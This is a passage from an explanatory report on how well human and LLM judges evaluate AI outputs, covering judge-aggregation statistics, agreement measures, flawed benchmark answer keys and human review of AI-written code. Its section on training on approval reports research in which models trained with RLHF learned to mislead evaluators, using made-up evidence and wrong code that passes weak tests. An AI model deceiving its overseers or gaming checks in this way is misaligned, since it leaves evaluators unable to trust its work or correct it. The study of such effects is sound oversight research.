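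2. Estimate the prevalence as the average of *q*. For each judge, estimate the share of wrong outputs caught, *h*, and the share of correct outputs rejected, *f*, by counting each output as partly wrong and partly correct.
3. Use these rates to calculate a new *q* for each output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers hardly change.

In the second step, a judge's *h* is the sum of *q* over the outputs the judge rejected, divided by the sum of *q* over all the outputs the judge saw. The formula for *f* is the same, with 1 − *q* in place of *q*. Suppose a judge rejects two outputs whose *q* values are 0.9 and 0.6 and accepts two whose *q* values are 0.3 and 0.2. Then *h* is 1.5/2.0, or 75%, and *f* is 0.5/2.0, or 25%.

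The third step multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by the same factors as before, *h*/*f* for each rejection and (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*) for each acceptance. The result can contradict the majority vote, as in this example adapted from Passonneau and Carpenter. One in five outputs is wrong, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The first two judges reject an output and the third accepts it.

| Judge | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected | Verdict | Factor |
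|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Reject | 1.88 |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Reject | 2.17 |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Accept | 0.125 |

Multiplying the starting odds by the three factors gives about 0.13, so the probability that the output is wrong is only 11%. The first two judges reject so many correct outputs that their rejections are weak evidence, while the third rarely accepts a wrong one. A judge who rejects 90% of correct outputs and 90% of wrong ones has a factor of 1 for either verdict, so that judge's verdict doesn't change the odds.

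Passonneau and Carpenter used the method on people's judgments of what a word meant in a given sentence. They collected 20 to 25 labels for most sentences from 228 workers on Mechanical Turk. Trained students had agreed with one another only 45% of the time on the verb "ask". With the workers' labels, the method assigned one meaning a probability of at least 99% in 83% of the sentences with "ask". The workers' labels cost 33 cents per sentence, while the students' cost 70 cents, even though most of the students' sentences had only one label.

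But 99% is the method's own estimate, and nobody had the right answers to check it against. The basic method assumes that, given the right answer, judges make mistakes independently. If most of them share a misunderstanding, the method treats their answer as right and lowers its estimate of the dissenting judge's accuracy. In the hash-map case, it would probably have counted the workers who expected 174 as right. It also needs enough verdicts from each person, so it can do little for a team of three reviewers who each judge a dozen outputs.

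### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement shows that judges are consistent, but consistent judges can make the same mistakes. If two people gave the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question, their kappa would be 1. Even if their mistakes are independent, two judges who are each right 80% of the time will agree on the wrong answer 4% of the time. Passonneau and Carpenter also describe a project to label names in text, in which several people missed the same names because those names were hard.

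Treating one person's verdicts as the truth causes a similar problem. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, a second judge's score then measures agreement with that person. If the person is right 80% of the time, a perfect judge scores 80%, while a judge who makes exactly the same mistakes scores 100%.

Several experts can still overlook many flaws, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems for testing AI systems. Each problem comes with tests that are used to decide whether a solution is correct. OpenAI had three software engineers review each problem independently and removed those with flawed tests or descriptions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that a model had not consistently solved. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another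 team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, such as tests that required a function name the description never mentioned.

The audit chose problems that the model had trouble with, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole set. But those 82 or so problems alone make up 16% of the 500. The later engineers had an advantage because the model's repeated failures had already shown which problems might be flawed.

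### When the question is ambiguous

Judges may also disagree because they are answering different questions. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, studied this at Google with AI-written patches, which are changes meant to fix a bug. Each patch passed the test that had exposed its bug, but a patch can pass by hiding the symptom. Three of the researchers each wrote their own list of what a valid fix required, then judged 52 patches for five bugs. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a version of kappa for several judges.

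When two of the researchers judged the patches using the same list of requirements, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. When one person judged the patches twice using two different lists, kappa was only 0.35 to 0.49. Much of the disagreement therefore came from differences in the requirements. The study was small and used the researchers' own judgments, but three new judges who used improved lists also reached a kappa of 0.66.

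Shi and colleagues then had three people judge each of 115 patches using a detailed list for each bug. They agreed unanimously on 81. After discussing the other 34, the researchers sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Patches |
|---|---|
| Someone overlooked a listed requirement | 15 |
| People disagreed about whether unnecessary changes were acceptable | 9 |
| The list was unclear, incomplete or contradictory | 8 |
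| People disagreed about whether the code worked | 2 |

The 15 oversights are ordinary mistakes, which a vote can correct if most judges read the list carefully. For the next 17 patches, a vote would only show which interpretation was more popular. Someone first has to decide whether a fix may include unrelated changes, and the judges can then apply that rule.

A shared list can also make people agree on the wrong verdict. A language model drafted the lists for 50 bugs, and engineers had to revise 44 of them. Ten drafts followed the known fix so closely that they would have ruled out other valid fixes. Judges who followed one of these drafts would have agreed with one another but rejected correct patches.

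Some questions may have no single right answer. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), He, Shan and colleagues reanalysed ratings of how well short messages describe changes to code. Six people had rated each message from 0 to 4. Only 8.5% of the messages got the same score from all six for describing what had changed, and nearly half got scores that differed by at least two points. Researchers usually take the median as the correct score, but a message with scores of 1 and 4 may be good by one reader's standards and poor by another's.

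Disagreement alone doesn't show whether a question is ambiguous or just hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed most about the same texts that divided people, and treats this as a sign that the texts or instructions were ambiguous. But a hard question with one clear answer could divide both groups too. The reasons people give for their answers are better evidence. In *VeriTrail* (2025), people checked claims against source articles. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, they found that some were mistakes and others were reasonable differences of interpretation. They replaced the majority's label where people had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions.

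Judges who discuss an output before deciding may adopt one another's mistakes, so it helps to collect each judge's verdict before any discussion. OpenAI did this when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, another set of programming problems. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers reviewed each problem that an automatic filter had flagged. Each engineer judged the problem from its description, tests and reference solution before reading the automatic analysis, and the engineers sent disagreements and doubtful cases for further review.

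## How well do people judge the work of AI systems?

People who judge the work of AI systems have much the same problem as software testers. There is often no automatic check, careful checking takes a long time, and wrong answers can look right. But AI systems also do open-ended work. Unlike `sum(5,3)`, which has one right result, a question such as why a company's sales peaked in certain weeks has several acceptable answers. A bad answer to that question may contain no false statements but fail to mention the holidays, and the judge has to notice the omission.

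Developers train language models partly on human approval, so when the people judging a model's outputs overlook its errors, training can make the model more convincing without correcting them.

### Do people check at all?

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Among the 890 people who gave usable answers to an open-ended question about checking, 75% said they checked results at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did.

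A quarter described comparing the results with other sources, such as websites found through a search engine. Those who didn't check often said the task was unimportant, they trusted the AI, or checking would use up the time they had saved. Some had checked at first and stopped once the answers kept turning out right. Stopping is reasonable after enough checks, but a short run of right answers is weak evidence that errors are rare.

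Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may not check results whose only errors are hard to spot. All these figures are self-reported, and people may check less often than they say.

Programmers don't always read AI-written code before using it. In the survey behind *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. Almost all respondents (99.1%) had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 78.5% had done so more than once or twice. These figures don't give an error rate, because someone who accepts thousands of changes will probably accept a bug eventually.

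Professional data analysts seem to check AI work in stages. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 analysts who first looked at what the AI had done, then checked whether the results made sense when something looked off.

People may also be far too sure of answers they got with an AI's help. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, compared how often people thought these answers were correct with how often they actually were. The largest gap was 80.8 percentage points, but this was a pilot with 23 people from one campus.

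### Business users and data analyses

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find shortcomings in AI-made analyses of a hypothetical TV company's sales. None had worked as a programmer or data scientist, but all regularly used marketing data at work. For each of eight tasks, a language model wrote and ran code, then explained its methods and results in ordinary language. The participants saw only the explanation, which the researchers had corrected where it didn't match the code.

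Virk and Liu tried hard to make people suspicious of the AI. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the best three earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

Even so, participants did not reliably notice any of the flaws. In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it had to explain why sales peaked on certain dates, but it did not consider holidays. Most participants missed this, although they worked in marketing or sales. When the AI looked for the best levels of factors such as advertising, it considered only levels that the company had used before, and nobody objected.

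None of these three flaws takes statistical training to notice. The participants could judge technical material to some extent, but they noticed explicit errors more often than omissions. They also raised some mistaken objections. For example, one manager wanted to use more of the data for testing the sales model than for building it. Virk and Liu did not report a false alarm rate.

Many of the flaws were noticed by only one participant. A team would therefore find more flaws by combining its members' lists than by voting, since a vote would discard anything only one person saw. The combined list would also include everyone's mistaken objections, which someone would have to filter out.

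Virk and Liu ran a second survey with 18 people, this time setting out each analysis as a list of steps. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the pricing error, compared with four of the nine who also saw two alternatives to each step, although the alternatives seemed to help with other tasks. These groups are too small to show which format is better.

### Reviewers and AI-written code

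Programmers say they are stricter with AI-written code than with a colleague's. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, compared such intentions with what people do. They had 32 practitioners review four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage was labelled for only some reviewers, so any difference had to come from the label.

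Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was more complex. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, and shorter jumps would have suggested closer reading. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many the reviewers found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

Rahman and colleagues summarise two experiments that measured how well people judged or repaired code. In one, with 28 participants, people who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures. In the other, by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. How hard the code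 is to understand may therefore matter more than whether reviewers know its origin. In the experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, programmers accepted about half of the incorrect model-written assertions, even though the functions were short.

A project's maintainers should be better judges of changes to it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know which patches were AI-written.

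The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had originally accepted. If those original decisions were right, the maintainers' false alarm rate was 32%, higher than the 25% for students reading generated tests. But the maintainers often asked for small improvements, and on average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable. They judged style and clarity as well as behaviour, and they couldn't run the tests. A project's standards may also have changed since it accepted a patch.

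METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which had only one attempt and could not respond to comments.

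Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept a share *m* of the bad ones, the share of good patches in the example is

(34% − *m*) / (68% − *m*)

With *m* at 10%, this gives 41% instead of 50%. A small side check suggests that *m* was lower. In it, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and approved a failing patch for only one problem. Taking *m* as 1/27 gives 47%, close to METR's figure. People who know a project well may therefore miss few serious faults, though some of the failing patches could have been easier to reject because they were badly written as well as wrong.

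### How often experts agree

Much AI work has no known right answer, so researchers report how often experts agree. Patwardhan and colleagues did this for GDPval, where professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses the verdicts of 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met a stated criterion. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts chose the better of two research reports. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether the criticisms in human-written and AI-written peer reviews were correct.

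| What two experts judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's work was better than an expert's | 70.8% | Not reported |
| Whether a health answer met a criterion | 77.5% | About 0.36 |
| Which of two research reports was better | 71.4% | 0.41 |
| Whether a reviewer's criticism was correct | 85.8% | 0.28 |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Its value for health answers is an estimate based on the 77% of verdicts in which a physician said the answer met the criterion.

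In GDPval, each verdict counts as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If two graders give *H*₁ and *H*₂, their agreement is

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time, so 70.8% agreement is about 21 points better than chance. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly because their work was easier to tell from an expert's. But chance agreement is also higher for a weak model. If two graders each prefer the model's work 12.5% of the time, they will agree on 78% of the comparisons even if their verdicts are unrelated.

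How often would graders have to be right to agree this much? Suppose that one piece of work is always better, that there are no ties, and that each grader is independently right with probability *a*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.708

This gives an *a* of about 82%, and a majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time. If graders all tend to overrate good-looking documents, they could agree just as often but be right less often.

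GDPval's graders considered style and layout along with correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 performed best overall and was strongest on appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. The work was not fully anonymous, because some models' outputs had recognisable features and Grok's occasionally included its name. A grader's preference for one piece of work is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than a judgement of whether its figures are right.

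People still disagree when they judge against a written criterion. The physicians disagreed on 19% to 30% of the health answers, depending on the topic, and they disagreed most when the topic was asking the user for more information. Experts comparing research reports agreed more on law reports (kappa 0.50) than on arts reports (0.35). All three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of the pairs, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random.

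In the peer reviews, two scientists could agree about most criticisms and still disagree about which ones were wrong. They agreed on 84.7% of the criticisms by human reviewers and 87.6% of those by AI reviewers, but kappa was 0.12 for the human criticisms and 0.47 for the AI ones. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, then when one called a human reviewer's criticism wrong, the other agreed only about one time in five. For an AI reviewer's criticism, the other agreed slightly more than half the time. This may be because the AI reviewers made clearer mistakes, while it was more often debatable whether a human reviewer was wrong.

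People also disagree when they score AI outputs on a scale. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business-school cases scored AI answers. On the ten assignments all three graded, fewer than half of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) tested whether added instructions improved AI analyses of lung cancer data. The instructions raised the experts' average rating by 0.39 points, but the two experts' ratings of the same analysis differed by an average of 0.67 points.

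Random disagreement partly cancels out over many verdicts, so GDPval can compare models using 1,980 comparisons per model even though a single comparison is unreliable. A study with two experts and a few outputs has too few verdicts for this. More comparisons also don't remove a preference that all the graders share.

### Errors in answer keys

Paying experts to judge every output is expensive, so benchmark makers usually have people write the right answers or the tests once. If one of those people makes a mistake, every model gets the wrong score on that question.

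OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that the tests in the original benchmark often demanded details that had little to do with the problem, and that many problem descriptions were too vague. Human reviewers were supposed to keep such cases out of SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's later audit still found that the tests for about 16% of its problems rejected working solutions.

A model that solved all 500 problems but failed the flawed tests would score about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. At that level, a higher score may mean that a model has learned what the flawed tests require. Some models had also seen solutions during training, which could help them pass a test that a model that hadn't seen them would fail.

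OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, audited it as well, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks as possibly broken. Engineers judged 249 of those to be broken (34.1% of the benchmark), while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

Some broken tests reject working solutions, while others check too little and accept incomplete ones. The engineers considered too little checking the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks. Only about 70% of the tasks were sound, but the best models passed 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

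The harder the questions, the fewer people can check the answer key. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects, and Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 specialists contributed them. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis used that version in its *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). A question may be left out because it is unclear or otherwise unsuitable, so the smaller number doesn't mean that 1,500 of the original answers were wrong.

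Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and that a model's mistakes are unrelated to these errors. Leaving aside questions where both are wrong, the key is wrong in 5% of its disagreements with a model that is right half the time, and in 32% of its disagreements with a model that is right 90% of the time. It is then worth having people re-examine the questions that good models fail, as OpenAI did.

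### Results that few people can judge

New research has no known correct answer to check against, and sometimes only the people who work on a question can judge an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the unpublished work's authors rejected both results.

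The original authors were probably the best judges available, since they knew the questions and had done the research. But hardly anyone else could check their verdicts. Authors may also prefer results that resemble their own, just as people who see a program's output tend to stay close to it.

Two rejections are also very little evidence about how often agents succeed. By the same calculation as for a sample without errors, they are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. The judges' reasons for a rejection can be more useful than the count, because other researchers can check whether the experiment had the problem the judges described.

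Such verdicts are easier to interpret when the judges also assess human work on the same question, without knowing who did it. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches, so without that comparison the AI patches would have looked worse than they were. For research, though, the comparison might require a human team to spend months on the question.

### Training on the judge's approval

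In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict these ratings. They then train the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. This works as intended if people rate an output highly only when it is good.

Using the same letters as before, the share of outputs that a judge approves is

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) + *p* × (1 − *h*)

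Here *f* is the judge's false alarm rate. Training can raise approval by reducing *p*, the share of outputs that are wrong. It can also raise approval by making the model's mistakes harder to notice, which reduces *h*, the share of wrong outputs that the judge catches. If 60% of the outputs are wrong and *h* falls by 18 percentage points, approval rises by about 11 points even though the model solves no more problems than before.

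Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a model's work on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had experience of reading and answering questions, and many were teachers, writers or editors. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

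The researchers compared each model before and after training, using 250 questions per task, and did not tell evaluators which version they were judging. They trained one version of the reading model on people's judgments of similar answers and another on general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The students checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

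| Task and training | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Missed faults before | Missed faults after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models became hardly any more accurate. To compare missed faults fairly, the researchers used only questions that both versions of a model had got wrong. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing.

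Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. Evaluators of programs also spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

The trained reading model's arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the model supported it with made-up statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, while wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first. One such program passed only 26.8% of the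 benchmark's tests, while the version from before the training passed 58.3%.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

The size of the effect probably depends on the time limits. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Nobody can read that carefully in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. People with more time might have caught more of the invented evidence. The experiment also used small models, with about seven billion parameters. The programming result is more directly about training on weak tests than about training on approval.

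Later experiments support parts of this explanation. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people accepted far more wrong answers when they could read a model's justification than when they could search the source. A model can therefore mislead people with a persuasive argument even if it has had no special training. However, METR's maintainers recognised failures of basic functionality in some patches that had passed the tests, so experienced judges can still catch mistakes that automatic tests miss. Neither experiment compared a model before and after training on approval, so they don't show how large the effect is in current models.

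A judge's error rates also depend on how developers trained the model. The students caught about 70% of the wrong programs the model wrote before the training and 52% of those it wrote afterwards, so a team that measures its reviewers on one model can't assume they will do as well on the next.

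## How much of the judging can a machine take over?

Language models already do much of the routine work of a human oracle. They write expected results, advise the people who judge outputs, and give verdicts themselves while people check a sample. But people still have to define the correct behaviour and measure how often the model is wrong.

### Letting a model write the oracle

A model that writes a test needs a source for the expected result. In the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the most common source was a written description of what the program should do, such as a comment or a requirement (35 studies). In 17 studies the model relied on the code or its existing tests, and in another 17 on what it had learned in training. Seven studies used criteria that a person supplied, and the remaining seven compared the program with an earlier version or another implementation.

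A model that works from the code can treat a fault as intended behaviour, as the test generator did with `sum`. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measures how often this happens. The researchers took 145 pull requests from three Python libraries and planted small faults in the changed code, such as a reversed comparison. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but another test could detect. They then gave the faulty code to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and allowed it up to six attempts to write a test for it.

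| What the test did | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated the fault as correct | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Revealed the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed with or without the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed with or without the fault | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a function failed when called with its defaults. The model wrote a test asserting that this call should raise an error.

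Test generators usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they would discard every test that revealed a fault. Of the tests they would keep, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas treated the faulty behaviour as correct. These shares apply only to changes that contain a fault the project's tests miss. The faults were artificial, and a stronger model might copy fewer of them into its tests.

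The researchers then followed 2,480 of the wrong tests through later versions of the projects. At the end, 83% to 91% of them still passed with the fault and would have failed without it. Most of the others no longer did, because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The developers' own tests eventually caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas ones.

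A person who read generated tests before accepting them could catch some of those that record a fault, though students who judged such tests missed about a third of the faulty ones. In Mughal and Bilal's review, human review helps decide the verdicts in only 11 of the 83 studies. People more often help evaluate the oracles, and in 37 studies they supplied the right answers. Most studies checked whether the model's oracle matched a known one. Only 13 planted faults to see whether the oracle caught them, even though 38 reported assertions that were too weak and only 11 reported ones that were too strict.

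Hiding the code from a model is one way to keep it from copying a fault. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with ten real bugs from a Java library. They wrote a plain-language requirement for each bug, and five models wrote oracles from the requirements alone. The best model's oracles agreed with the researchers' own oracles 89% of the time and with the program's behaviour 86% of the time. Four of the five models matched the requirement better than the program, but the weakest model matched the requirement only 66% of the time. Ma and Eisty wrote the requirements after seeing how developers had fixed each bug, so the requirements may have been clearer than those in ordinary projects.

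Without the code, the model has to work out the right answer itself. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined incorrect tests that a model had written from descriptions of programming problems. On six of their seven collections of problems, 80% to 91% of the errors were in the expected output and the rest were in the input. Their tool has a model write its own version of the program, checks the expected outputs against it and revises those that fail. With GPT-4.1 Mini, 58% of the expected outputs on one difficult collection were correct, compared with 46% for the best earlier method. The check can't catch a misreading of the description that affects both the program and the expected output.

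### Dividing cases between people and a model

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied how people and an AI system can share fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Skilled human raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI system searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed with that verdict. Separately, 475 people recruited online rated the same sentences without help.

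The researchers then tried a simple rule for combining the two. They used the system's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the people's majority verdict otherwise.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI system | 87.7% |
| AI system, or people if its confidence was low | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the system had found | 91.3% |

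The rule sent only 280 sentences (15%) to people. On these, the system was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority judgment was right 71.3% of the time. The rule worked because the system's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and because people, although less accurate than the system overall, were more accurate on the sentences that were difficult for it.

But people never see the cases where the system is confident and wrong. Based on the published figures, the system was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept. Even if people had judged the other 280 perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

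Jain and colleagues tested how the system could help people with the difficult sentences by showing different groups different parts of its output. People who saw only its search results and quotations from websites did best. When the system's verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

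A group that also saw the system's reasoning and verdict was right 86% of the time when the system was right. But when the system was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, which is the automation bias described earlier. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Another group saw two arguments for opposite verdicts and did about as well as people without help. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, so they may have ignored it.

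Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part in the round that produced 91.3%. In a later round, unaided individuals reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the rule with unaided people reached 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and seeing the system's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate on the difficult sentences. A team that adopts such a rule therefore has to measure it again as its people and models improve.

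### Critiques written by models

A model can also list possible errors and leave the verdict to a person. Litvak (2026) tested this in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, because they often missed different errors.

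That is a good reason to combine several critiques, but someone has to read them all. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many mistaken criticisms a reader would have to reject to find those 93 errors. If checking a criticism takes ten minutes, as in the earlier cost example, 100 mistaken ones would take almost 17 hours. The planted errors may have been easier or harder to find than errors in real papers.

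The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The business users who checked AI-made sales analyses often overlooked omissions too, so a human reader may not catch the ones the models miss. A reader could start with a list of what such a paper should report, like how many participants dropped out, and look for each item.

### Letting a model judge while people audit it

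An LLM judge is a language model that gives the verdicts itself. Mughal and Bilal used one, Claude Opus 4.8, to select the studies for their review. It read 2,245 titles and abstracts and kept 178. Two people then independently read all 178 and a random tenth of the 2,067 it had rejected, without seeing its verdicts.

People read 207 of the records that the model had rejected and found one it should have kept. At that rate, the model would have wrongly rejected about nine of the 1,860 records that nobody checked, though the true number could be anywhere from none to about 50. The people also read the 178 records that the model had kept and removed 64. In total, they read 385 records instead of 2,245, or 83% fewer. The risk of wrong rejections was reasonable for a review, where a few missing studies would change little, but the same error rate could be unacceptable for prescriptions.

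Experts don't always notice when an LLM judge is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of a system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They were about as good at telling right from wrong as the students who judged generated tests (*d′* = 1.13), but much more willing to accept an output (*c* = 0.72, compared with 0.12 for the students). They changed their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong output (21%) as after seeing a correct one (17%).

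### Correcting a judge's average

An LLM judge can make many individual mistakes and still help a team estimate how often a program fails. The method, prediction-powered inference, uses a small set of human verdicts to measure the judge's bias and then subtracts it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that comes to

estimated share of wrong outputs = *J* − (*Jₛ* − *Hₛ*)

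Here *J* is the share of outputs that the LLM judge rejects in a large set that no person checks. A person and the judge both assess a separate random sample, in which the judge rejects a share *Jₛ* and the person rejects a share *Hₛ*.

Suppose a machine judge rejects 20% of 10,000 outputs. In a sample of 200 others, it rejects 36 (18%) and a person rejects 28 (14%). The judge's rate in the sample is four percentage points too high, so subtracting four points from 20% gives an estimated 16% of outputs that are wrong. The person's verdicts alone would have given 14%, but the judge's lower rejection rate in the sample than in the large set suggests that the sample happened to contain a smaller share of wrong outputs.

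The method also makes the estimate more precise if the judge and the person usually agree. With *n* outputs in the large set, *m* in the sample and a share *D* of the sample on which they disagree, the standard error is

√[*J*(1 − *J*)/*n* + (*D* − (*Jₛ* − *Hₛ*)²)/*m*]

If the machine judge and the person disagree on 12 of the 200 outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the human verdicts alone. Without the judge, a person would have to check about 390 outputs to get the same precision. If they disagreed on 24 outputs, the judge would add no precision.

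The person still has to check enough outputs to measure the bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that the method can do worse than ignoring the judge when there are very few human labels. The software it describes therefore requires at least 15 labels. The checked outputs also have to be a random sample, or the team has to correct for how it chose them.

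A more serious problem is that the formula treats the human verdicts as the truth. Suppose that 10% of a program's outputs are wrong and that the LLM judge is perfect, so *J* and *Jₛ* are both about 10%. The person who checks the sample catches 67% of the wrong outputs and rejects 25% of the correct ones, as in the earlier examples. This person will reject about

0.1 × 67% + 0.9 × 25% = 29.2%

The "corrected" estimate is then 10% − (10% − 29.2%), or 29.2%. The human errors have turned a correct estimate into one nearly three times the true value, and more labels from the same person would make it look more precise without making it more accurate.

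If the team knows the person's error rates, it can undo this. With *h* and *f* as before, the true share of wrong outputs is

(*Hₛ* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

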